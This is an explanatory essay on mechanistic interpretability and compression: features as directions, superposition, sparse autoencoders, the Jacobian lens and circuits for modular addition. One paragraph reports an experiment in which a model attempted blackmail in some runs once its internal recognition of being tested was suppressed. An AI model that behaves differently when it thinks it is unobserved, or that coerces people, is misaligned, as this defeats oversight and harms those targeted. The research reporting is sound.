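# What successful neural networks explain, and whether they can be simplified without losing performance

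## What is a trained network, and what would count as explaining or simplifying it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another. The network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or codes that stand for words, multiplies and adds them many times, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for every word that might come next. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, a large language model can have billions or even trillions of weights. Developers start with random values, and over trillions of attempts to predict the next word of a text, an algorithm adjusts those values in the direction that makes the right word slightly more likely.

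A trained network often works very well, but nobody yet fully understands how. Some researchers try to work out what happens inside it. Others try to make it smaller, since every weight uses memory and computing time. It is not obvious whether either effort helps the other, partly because "explain", "simpler" and "as good as before" can each mean several things.

### A network small enough to work by hand

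Suppose a network has to output the larger of two numbers, which it holds as a list, (a, b). A single neuron multiplies a by 1 and b by −1, adds the two products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. This last step is called ReLU. Without some step like this, any stack of layers could be replaced by one big multiplication. The network then multiplies the neuron's value by 1 and adds it to the second entry of the list, and the updated entry is the output.

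For the input (5, 3), the neuron's value is 5 − 3 = 2, and the output is 3 + 2 = 5. For (3, 5), the sum is 3 − 5 = −2, so the neuron's value is 0 and the output is 5 + 0 = 5. The multipliers 1, −1 and 1 are weights, which stay the same for every input. The neuron's values, 2 and 0, are activations, which change with the input.

Training would find those weights by trial and correction. Suppose the last weight, w, starts at 0.5. On (5, 3) the network then outputs 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, but the right answer is 5. The training loss measures how wrong the output is. With squared error, it is (4 − 5)² = 1. The loss as a function of w is (2w − 2)², which has slope −4 at w = 0.5, so raising w slightly will lower the loss. The training algorithm moves w a small distance against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, w goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the output rises to 4.4 and the loss falls to 0.36. Further steps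 bring w close to 1. Training a large network adjusts all of its weights this way at once.

### The transformer in outline

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer takes its input from them and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. GPT-3, the large OpenAI model the paper uses for comparison, has 96 layers, and in large models the vector can have tens of thousands of entries.

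Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. A layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the current token, plus a key vector and a value vector for that token and every earlier one. It scores each key by multiplying it with the query entry by entry and adding up the products, then converts the scores into shares that sum to 1. It mixes the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the mix by another set of weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. In "The cat was hungry, so it", a head might give "cat" a share of 0.9 when processing "it", so the information it adds to the vector for "it" would come mostly from "cat".

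The other part is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write what it adds to the stream as

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the token's vector, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants that training also sets, and σ is a step such as ReLU. The network that finds the larger of two numbers is an MLP of exactly this form. Its residual stream is (a, b), it has one neuron, and both constants are zero. A real MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Leaving out a rescaling step, a whole layer is then

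h′ = h + Attention(h)
new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

so the vector at the top of the stack equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added on the way. This is a convenience for anyone who wants to explain the network, because they can ask what each part contributed to the sum.

A final table of weights turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Researchers usually report the exponential of that average, called the perplexity, where lower is better.

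### What an explanation could be about

Nothing about the larger-of-two network is hidden. Even so, someone who asks for an explanation of it could want quite different things.

One way to explain a trained network is to describe the training procedure that produced its weights: the examples, the squared error, the slope and the step size. For large networks, this is the part that people understand best. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that developers only need to design the training process and almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

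They could instead want to know what the network computes between input and output. The small network computes how much a exceeds b and adds the excess to b. The field of mechanistic interpretability looks for accounts like this in real networks. Such an account often describes a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that is enough to produce a given behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a fairly demanding standard for these accounts. An account must identify particular parts, show how they combine, predict what happens on new examples, and be testable by intervening on the network. The account of the small network meets this standard. It predicts, for instance, that if an experimenter forces the neuron to zero (an ablation), the output will be b regardless of a. On (5, 3), the output does drop from 5 to 3.

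An explanation of this network should match its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Someone could claim that the network takes the average of a and b and adds half the gap between them. This gives the right answer for every pair, such as 4 + 1 = 5 for (5, 3), but it is a false description of the network, which never computes an average. The claim has what *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls behavioural faithfulness, because its outputs match the model's, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match as well.

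Finally, they could want to know why the task can be solved in this way at all. The reason is the identity max(a, b) = b + max(a − b, 0), which would hold even if nobody had ever trained a network. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) use the example of bird flight, where aerodynamics constrains anything that flies, and different species flap and soar differently within those constraints. Their framework comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level), the representations and procedure it uses (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (the implementation level).

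An explanation at the level of the problem can give sharp predictions without looking inside the network. Language models are trained to predict text, so we might expect them to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should not matter. Ku and colleagues describe a test of this in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. This explains a good deal about why GPT-4 fails where it does, but it doesn't identify which weights are responsible.

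Networks can also succeed for the same reason even when their parts differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks that do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 on a twelve-hour clock gives 2. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the circuits in such networks all solve the problem the same way. The paper identifies one abstract solution behind circuits that behave differently. So a researcher could describe one of these circuits correctly without knowing why it works, or know the abstract solution and be unable to find it in a particular network.

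Marr's levels can be used to explain either how a network learns or how the trained network works. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that some earlier work applied the levels to the learning process, so "the algorithm" meant the learning algorithm. That may be useful for designing a training run, but it doesn't explain what the trained network represents or what procedure it follows.

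According to Sharkey and colleagues, a person understands a network's decision-making well enough when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to meet another practical goal, such as controlling it better. A list of the weights alone does not provide this understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers already know the network perfectly at that level, and can measure or change any number in it, but still do not understand it.

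### Simpler in which sense?

Engineers have three main ways to reduce the memory or computation needed to run a trained network. Pruning removes either single weights, by setting them to zero (unstructured pruning), or whole neurons, attention heads or layers (structured pruning). Engineers often then train the network further to restore lost performance, which is called recovery training. Quantization keeps every weight but stores each with fewer bits, perhaps 4 instead of 16. Distillation trains a second, usually smaller network (the student) to imitate the outputs of the original (the teacher).

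Whether the result is simpler depends on whether "simpler" means having fewer parts, taking fewer bits to describe, or being easier for a person to follow. For example, a hypothetical layer might have 1,000 weights of 16 bits each and some neurons that respond to both cats and cars. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives cats and cars as an example of unrelated concepts that a single neuron can respond to.

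| Version of the layer | Nonzero weights | Bits needed | What a neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 16,000 | Cats and cars |
| Half the weights pruned | 500 | 9,000 (8,000, plus 1,000 to mark which weights remain) | Still cats and cars |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 1,000 | 4,000 | Still cats and cars |
| Rewritten with one neuron per concept | 3,000 | At least 48,000 | Cats, or cars |

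Pruning gives the fewest parts here, and quantization gives the shortest description. The version that a person could follow most easily has the most parts and the longest description.

The figures are made up, but there are reasons to expect the pattern in real networks. Bereska and Gavves describe the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more features (properties of the input) than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. On that view, an ordinary network resembles a compressed copy of a larger, sparser one with a neuron for each concept, so someone trying to understand it might want to make it bigger. Elhage and colleagues likewise expect that the most readable way to write a computation usually won't be the most efficient.

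Brevity is still relevant to understanding, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the two are closely related. In their example, an equation and a starting position replace a long table of a pendulum's positions, and the equation explains the table because it captures a regularity in it. But they also observe that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. A shorter version seems to help only when it is in terms that a person can use. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar point about image classifiers, which researchers had compressed to roughly 100,000 parameters without making them meaningfully understandable to people.

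### What "without losing effectiveness" can mean

People who compress a network usually claim that it still works as well as the original dense model, in which nearly all the weights are nonzero. They may mean that it has the same loss, the same benchmark scores, or the same output for each input. If every output probability is identical, the loss and scores must be too, but two networks with the same loss and scores can still give different outputs for the same input.

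Compressing a network can change its predictions without changing its average loss, because improvements on some tokens can offset declines on others. Suppose a text contains two tokens, and the original network gives each a probability of 0.4, while the compressed copy gives one 0.8 and the other 0.2. Since 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8 × 0.2, both networks have a perplexity of 2.5, and therefore the same average loss. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to using perplexity as a test of compression.

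Benchmark scores have the same weakness. Suppose two classifiers each label 100 pictures and get 90 right. If classifier A is wrong on pictures 1 to 10 and classifier B on pictures 11 to 20, they disagree on 20 pictures. If both are wrong on pictures 1 to 10 and make the same mistakes, they disagree on none. They can't disagree on more than 20, because at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree, and they make only 20 errors in total. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) states the general rule that disagreement is at most the sum of the two error rates, and that accuracy alone does not show where below that limit it lies. A better score does not guarantee agreement either. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), replacing a model that has 90% accuracy with one that has 91% could change anywhere from 1% to 19% of predictions.

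A compressed copy starts from the original's own weights, so we might hope it does much better than the worst case. Dutta and colleagues compared language models with copies quantized under six schemes, using seven benchmarks, and found that the copies' accuracy was within 2% of the originals'. But under every scheme except the most cautious, a substantial share of answers, up to 13.6%, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They therefore suggest judging a compressed model by its distance from the original as well as by its scores.

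Equal outputs can mean that the model's top choice stays the same or, more strictly, that all of its probabilities do. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared the two across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. Felicio measured the change in probabilities by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, averaged over tokens. The share of top choices that changed was close to this measure, with a median ratio of share to total variation of 1.05, so a total variation of 0.05 means that roughly one top choice in twenty is different.

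The right standard depends on the use. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the job closely resembles the benchmark. Felicio gives examples of users who need exact agreement, including people who run regression tests across versions of a model. A researcher who studies a pruned network to learn about the original needs more than any of these standards provides. Two networks can agree on every input and still compute their outputs by different steps, as the two formulas for the larger of a and b do.

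## What is known about how trained networks represent things?

When a language model processes the word "spider", every layer holds a list of thousands of numbers for that word. The list may record that a spider is an animal, that it has eight legs and that the word is a noun, but the numbers aren't labeled. Most research on what they mean starts from the idea that each property, or feature, has its own direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that the network adds to the list in larger or smaller amounts. This idea has led to some impressive experiments, but it doesn't seem to hold for every feature, and the most popular tool for finding the directions has done poorly in recent tests.

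### Features as directions

Barez and colleagues write the linear representation hypothesis as

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where h(x) is the activation vector for an input x, each φ is the direction of one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature for this input. To estimate a strength, we take the dot product of h and φ, which is how an attention head scores a key against a query. On the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept works like this. On the weak version, only some do.

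Inside an MLP, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives us some reason to look for features in individual neurons. That reason doesn't apply to individual entries of the residual stream, because we could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same computation with different numbers in every entry.

Linear probes test whether a feature has a direction. A researcher collects the activations h for labelled examples, such as sentences in the past and present tense, fits a vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for one group and negative for the other, and then tests the probe on new sentences. Barez and colleagues count the success of such probes across many models and concepts as evidence for the weak version.

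A probe can recover information that the network never uses. Suppose we add a third input, c, to the network that finds the larger of a and b, and set every weight on c to zero. The probe w = (0, 0, 1) recovers c perfectly, even though c doesn't affect the output. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with its target. For example, a probe for "a doctor wrote this" might only detect medical vocabulary.

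Steering avoids this problem by changing the activation. The researcher replaces h with h + αv, where v might be the difference between the average activation on texts about a concept and on other texts. If the model's behaviour shifts in the expected way, and adding a random vector of the same size has no such effect, then later layers respond to that direction. Researchers have used a single direction to make language models refuse requests more or less often. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be the only or complete way the model represents refusal. Adding a large vector can also produce activations that no ordinary input would, so successful steering doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction.

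### Three features in two dimensions

If there are enough dimensions, every feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others, and the dot products recover the strengths exactly. On the superposition hypothesis there are too many features for that, so the directions must overlap. The simplest interesting case has three features and two dimensions, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

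f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5. If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the network stores h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃. Reading feature 1 back gives

f₁·h = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

The last two terms are interference from the other features. Since they are negative, a ReLU can often remove them.

| True strengths | Stored vector | Readouts | Readouts after ReLU |
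|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network's output is exactly right. When two are active, it underestimates both or loses the weaker one, and when all three are equally active, it loses them all. How well this arrangement works therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 3% of inputs have at least one active feature, and about 1% of those have more than one. If each is active half the time, 57% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. When features are rare, the network does much better this way than by giving two features a dimension each and always ignoring the third.

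The example also shows why individual neurons can be hard to interpret. The first entry of h is x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃, so it responds to all three features.

Larger spaces have room for many more directions with less overlap. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about ±0.1. A ReLU alone won't remove the positive overlaps. Subtracting a small constant first will, but it also removes faint features.

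It is less certain that superposition occurs in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and that methods designed to undo superposition can find readable features even when there is no superposition. So finding such neurons or features in a language model doesn't prove that superposition occurs there.

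### Learning a dictionary

Probes require a researcher to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for directions without being told what to look for. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

This has the same form as an MLP, with f a step such as ReLU. The list z has many more entries than x, often 16 to 64 times as many, but training keeps most of them at zero. Each entry is called a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training minimises the average of

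‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, so a larger λ gives fewer active latents and usually a worse reconstruction.

The SAE's penalty is meant to favor the true features, and in the example above it does. When feature 2 is active with strength 1, a dictionary that contains f₂ reconstructs the vector (−0.5, 0.87) with one latent, for a penalty of 1 × λ. A dictionary of directions along the two axes also reconstructs it exactly, but needs two latents with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37 × λ.

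In 2023 researchers used this method on small transformers and found latents for features such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. By 2024 they had scaled it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4, with dictionaries of millions of latents. Many latents were much easier to describe than neurons, and researchers could change a model's behaviour by turning some of them up. At the time it was reasonable to hope that a big enough dictionary would list most of what a model represents. Researchers have since used latents from such dictionaries as the parts of attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model reached a particular output.

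### What the dictionaries get wrong

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the true features. To know the true features in advance, they generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance (how much the activations differ from their average) but found almost none of the features. One of these three, BatchTopK, had a latent close to the true direction (a cosine above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

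Real features probably differ a lot in how common they are. When the researchers made the features in their test differ in this way, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a bad result for anyone who wants to use SAEs to find rare but important features. The test was artificial, though, because its features were random directions, and the features of a real model may have structure that makes them easier to find.

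Nobody knows which features a real model uses, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with ones whose training they had restricted. They fixed the latents' directions at random values in one version, fixed the encoder weights in another, and let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start in a third. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. The restricted SAEs scored 0.69 against 0.72 for how well a few latents could pick out a known concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model.

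The third version is less random than it sounds, because its directions could move up to about 37 degrees from where they started (a cosine of 0.8). A direction that moves this far towards a real feature ends up with a cosine of about 0.6 with it, compared with nearly zero at the start. So these SAEs could have learned something about real features, and the results are mainly evidence against treating the scores as proof that an SAE has found the right ones. The results also suggest why SAEs that differ only in their random starting values can end up with different dictionaries, which Korznikov and colleagues list among the known problems. If many sets of directions do nearly as well, training could settle on any of them.

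The reconstruction is also incomplete. In the same experiments, the ordinary BatchTopK SAE explained 85% of the variance.

Even a perfect reconstruction can give misleading features. Suppose a model represents a dog as "animal" plus "dog", two directions at right angles with strength 1 each. A dictionary with one latent for each direction incurs a penalty of 2 × λ. But if the "dog" latent tilts to point halfway between them, it can reconstruct the dog by itself with strength 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41 × λ. The "animal" latent then stays at zero for dogs, a problem called feature absorption. An animal detector based on that latent would work on cats and cows but fail on dogs. A related problem is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary may break the "dog" latent up into latents for particular breeds or contexts. It is then unclear how many features the model has, since the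 number found depends on the dictionary size the researcher picked.

A stricter test of SAEs is to apply them to untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with randomized weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent from texts that activated it, and the researchers scored the description by how well a model could use it to tell which words activated the latent. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were similar for the random and trained networks. The scores fell to near chance in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

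Presumably the SAEs were detecting structure in the text. A latent that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and even a random network preserves some information about its input word. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different words activated each latent. Latents in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as expected if features were becoming more abstract, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few. The usual score doesn't detect this effect of training.

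SAEs have also had disappointing results on practical tasks. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary linear probes were better than SAEs at spotting harmful intent in users' messages, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. Probes have the advantage of labelled examples, so this doesn't show that SAE features are meaningless, but it weakens the case for using them when labels are available.

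### Features that are curves or circles

Some features don't fit the picture of one direction per concept. For example, it would be more natural for a network to place the hours on a clock around a circle than to give each hour its own direction. If midnight is at (1, 0), three o'clock at (0, 1) and six o'clock at (−1, 0), then moving forward three hours is a rotation by 90 degrees. If we instead steer by adding the vector for three o'clock to the one for midnight, we get (1, 1), which points to half past one and is 1.41 times too long.

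Barez and colleagues list several kinds of counterexample to the strong linear hypothesis. These include small networks that do clock arithmetic, and the circles that Engels and others found in language models for the days of the week and the months. Other representations are curves that don't close. For example, a language model that has to break lines at a fixed width keeps track of its position in the line. Researchers found that they could describe this representation either as a family of separate features, each active over part of the line, or as a single curve along which the activation moves.

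A sparse autoencoder would tend to describe a model's representation of position in a line as a family of separate features. That description is true, and it may be good enough for predicting when the model will start a new line. But it leaves out which positions are next to each other, which is probably what makes the representation useful to the model.

### Words that a model could say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different method to look for directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

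If we nudge an activation slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors for that token and for later ones. For a small nudge, a table of numbers called the Jacobian describes the effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over token positions and 1,000 prompts, to get one table J for each layer. To read an activation h, they compute

softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

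where norm rescales the vector, and W_U and softmax are the model's own final step from a vector to word probabilities. This gives a ranked list of words. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They use the name J-space for what a model can express by combining a few of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the intended answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

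Gurnee and colleagues also represented the middle steps without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same step. They did this because the lens picks out directions that affect the output, so an effect from changing those directions would be unsurprising. They split each averaged vector into a part inside the J-space, which had roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

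This should make us more worried about the variance that SAEs leave out. A small share of the variance can have most of the effect on a model's output, so a reconstruction that misses 15% of the variance could be missing something the model depends on. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that a direction chosen by this kind of averaging can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance.

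Gurnee and colleagues also give an example of information that is present but unused. They showed the model passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. After they swapped it for "French", the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage after the same swap, it carried on in fluent Spanish. A probe alone would have found the language in both cases, without showing that the model used this information only in the first.

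When researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, across a range of layers, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but it did much worse at translation, summarising and multi-step questions. The researchers compare this to the global workspace theory of the brain, which says that many specialised processes run separately and share a small amount of information through a common store.

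How closely this resembles the brain's workspace is debatable. The model's workspace holds about 25 active word directions, but far fewer separate ideas. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain's workspace, regard the finding as a landmark. But they note that the model largely lacks the recurrent activity that sustains the brain's workspace, and that its J-space uses the same units as everything else instead of dedicated cells. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

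In the same commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps and that the lens gives partial access to it. He is less convinced by some of the more detailed claims about this memory's structure, and he expects the lens to miss things and produce false positives.

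One of his objections concerns a test in which Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive. The model never did so in 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it remarked that the situation looked like a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Removing the model's internal recognition of the test may have changed its decision. Nanda suggests a more boring explanation, that the intervention partly just stops the model from writing such words, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect. Comparing the intervention with simply banning the words from the output would help separate the two explanations.

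The lens is also limited because it has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. Averaging also favours directions whose effects are consistent across contexts, according to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. If a direction made a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, its average effect could be zero, and the lens would miss it however much the model used it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) separates effects on nearby tokens from effects concentrated at a few positions, which the lens combines. A word in the readout may therefore be one the model is about to output or a concept stored for later use.

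These experiments support the view that some intermediate concepts have reusable directions. They provide much less evidence about the activity outside the J-space, which is most of the activity, or about how concepts get into the J-space.

### Does good performance require orderly representations?

A network that performs well may still be poorly organised inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are fractured, with one concept split into disconnected pieces, and entangled, so that changing one behaviour disturbs others that should be independent. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture, comparing ones that had evolved through an open-ended search with conventionally trained ones that drew the same pictures. The evolved networks were much better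 organised inside, even though the outputs matched.

This shows that a network can produce good outputs without tidy representations. How much the problem affects large language models is less clear, because they have to handle a huge variety of inputs, which might push them to reuse concepts.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives some evidence on whether a model uses the same representation of a concept for different kinds of question. If a model kept one copy of "France" for questions about capitals and another for questions about languages, a single swap shouldn't work for both. They tried the same swaps across 16 kinds of question, and the answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. So at least some concepts seem to have a shared representation. The failures might reflect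 fractured concepts, but they might equally be due to the lens, if the model's direction for a number doesn't match the one for the corresponding word. Nanda gives a reason to expect a mixture of shared and separate representations. A shared direction is useful when many parts of the network need a concept, but when only one part produces it and only one other part reads it, any encoding works.

A more optimistic hypothesis is that different models come to represent things in similar ways as they improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version, the Platonic representation hypothesis, under which models trained on different kinds of data converge because the data all come from the same world. Two models can represent things similarly even if their internal numbers differ, so researchers can check whether the same inputs are close together in both. For instance, they can take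 each picture or sentence and compare its nearest neighbours in the two models.

Nanda's replication is modest evidence for convergence, because Qwen and Claude come from different companies and the same method worked on both. But it only shows that the two have a similar kind of structure, and both are transformers trained on large amounts of human text. If random networks can inherit readable features from their input, as Heap and colleagues' results suggest, then two models might resemble each other partly because they process the same text. A convincing test would need to subtract the similarity between untrained networks, and would ideally compare models that share neither data nor architecture. Barez and colleagues list convergence among the field's core hypotheses that nobody has yet rigorously proven.

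### Established, contested and unknown

I would treat the weak linear hypothesis as established.

Many concepts have directions in a model's activations that researchers can both read and use to change the model's behaviour, but counterexamples rule out the claim that every concept has one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also reconstruct activations well and get good interpretability scores without having found the true features.

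Researchers still dispute whether superposition explains why neurons in large models respond to unrelated things. They also dispute whether SAE latents are the model's own units or just one convenient way of dividing up its activations. The evidence for a shared working memory is better, since it includes interventions and a replication, but the memory's detailed structure and the comparison with the brain are still open to dispute. Fractured representations clearly occur in small networks, but nobody has established how common they are in large ones.

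Nobody knows how many features a large model has, or whether there is a definite number, since features can split or form curves. Researchers also don't know how much of a model's activity would remain undescribed even if they found every direction that corresponds to a word.

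## How much of a network's computation has been explained?

Researchers can find a direction that represents "spider" in a model without knowing how the model gets from "spider" to 8, its number of legs. To explain that step, they have to find the parts of the network that compute it and describe what each part contributes. They have done this almost completely for some small networks that do modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. In large language models, they have explained parts of particular behaviours, and they disagree about whether trying to explain the rest is worthwhile.

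### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers start with a behaviour narrow enough to measure. For example, a language model should continue "When Ann and Bob got home, Bob gave the keys to" with "Ann". The researchers also write a second prompt that changes only who gives the keys, "When Ann and Bob got home, Ann gave the keys to", where the answer is "Bob". For each prompt, they record the model's score for "Ann" minus its score for "Bob". Suppose this difference is +3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second.

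Activation patching tests which parts of the model account for the difference. The researchers run the second prompt, save one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, and run the first prompt again with the saved activation in place of the original. If the score falls from 3 to 1, the patch has produced (3 − 1) / (3 − (−3)), or one third, of the full change. The head therefore carries some of the information about who gave the keys. The researchers repeat this for every head and layer to map where the relevant information is.

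Researchers keep the parts with large effects as a candidate circuit and test it as a whole. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when they ablate only the circuit. Both tests matter because a network can contain spare copies of the same mechanism. For example, suppose a smoke alarm has two neurons that each output 1 when there is smoke, and it sounds if their sum is at least 1. Either neuron is sufficient on its own and neither is necessary, so someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

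This procedure gives a list of parts. Somebody still has to work out what the parts compute, usually by hand.

### A small network that adds on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

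Its method is easiest to follow on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which gives (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

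The results, 0.5 and 0.87, give the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 12, because 12 hours is a full turn of the circle. Finally, the network gives every possible answer a score, cos(x + y − z), where z is the angle of that answer. Here 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only 3 degrees apart, so an answer that is wrong by 1 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network avoids this by using several circles at once. Nanda and colleagues found that their main network relied on five "key frequencies": 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, adding 1 moves a number 14/113 of the way round, about 45 degrees, so an answer wrong by 1 scores only 0.71. But eight such steps make almost a full turn, so an answer wrong by 8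 still scores 0.998. At frequency 35, that answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the answer wrong by 8 totals 1.4.

To check this account, the researchers replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss on pairs it had not trained on.

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
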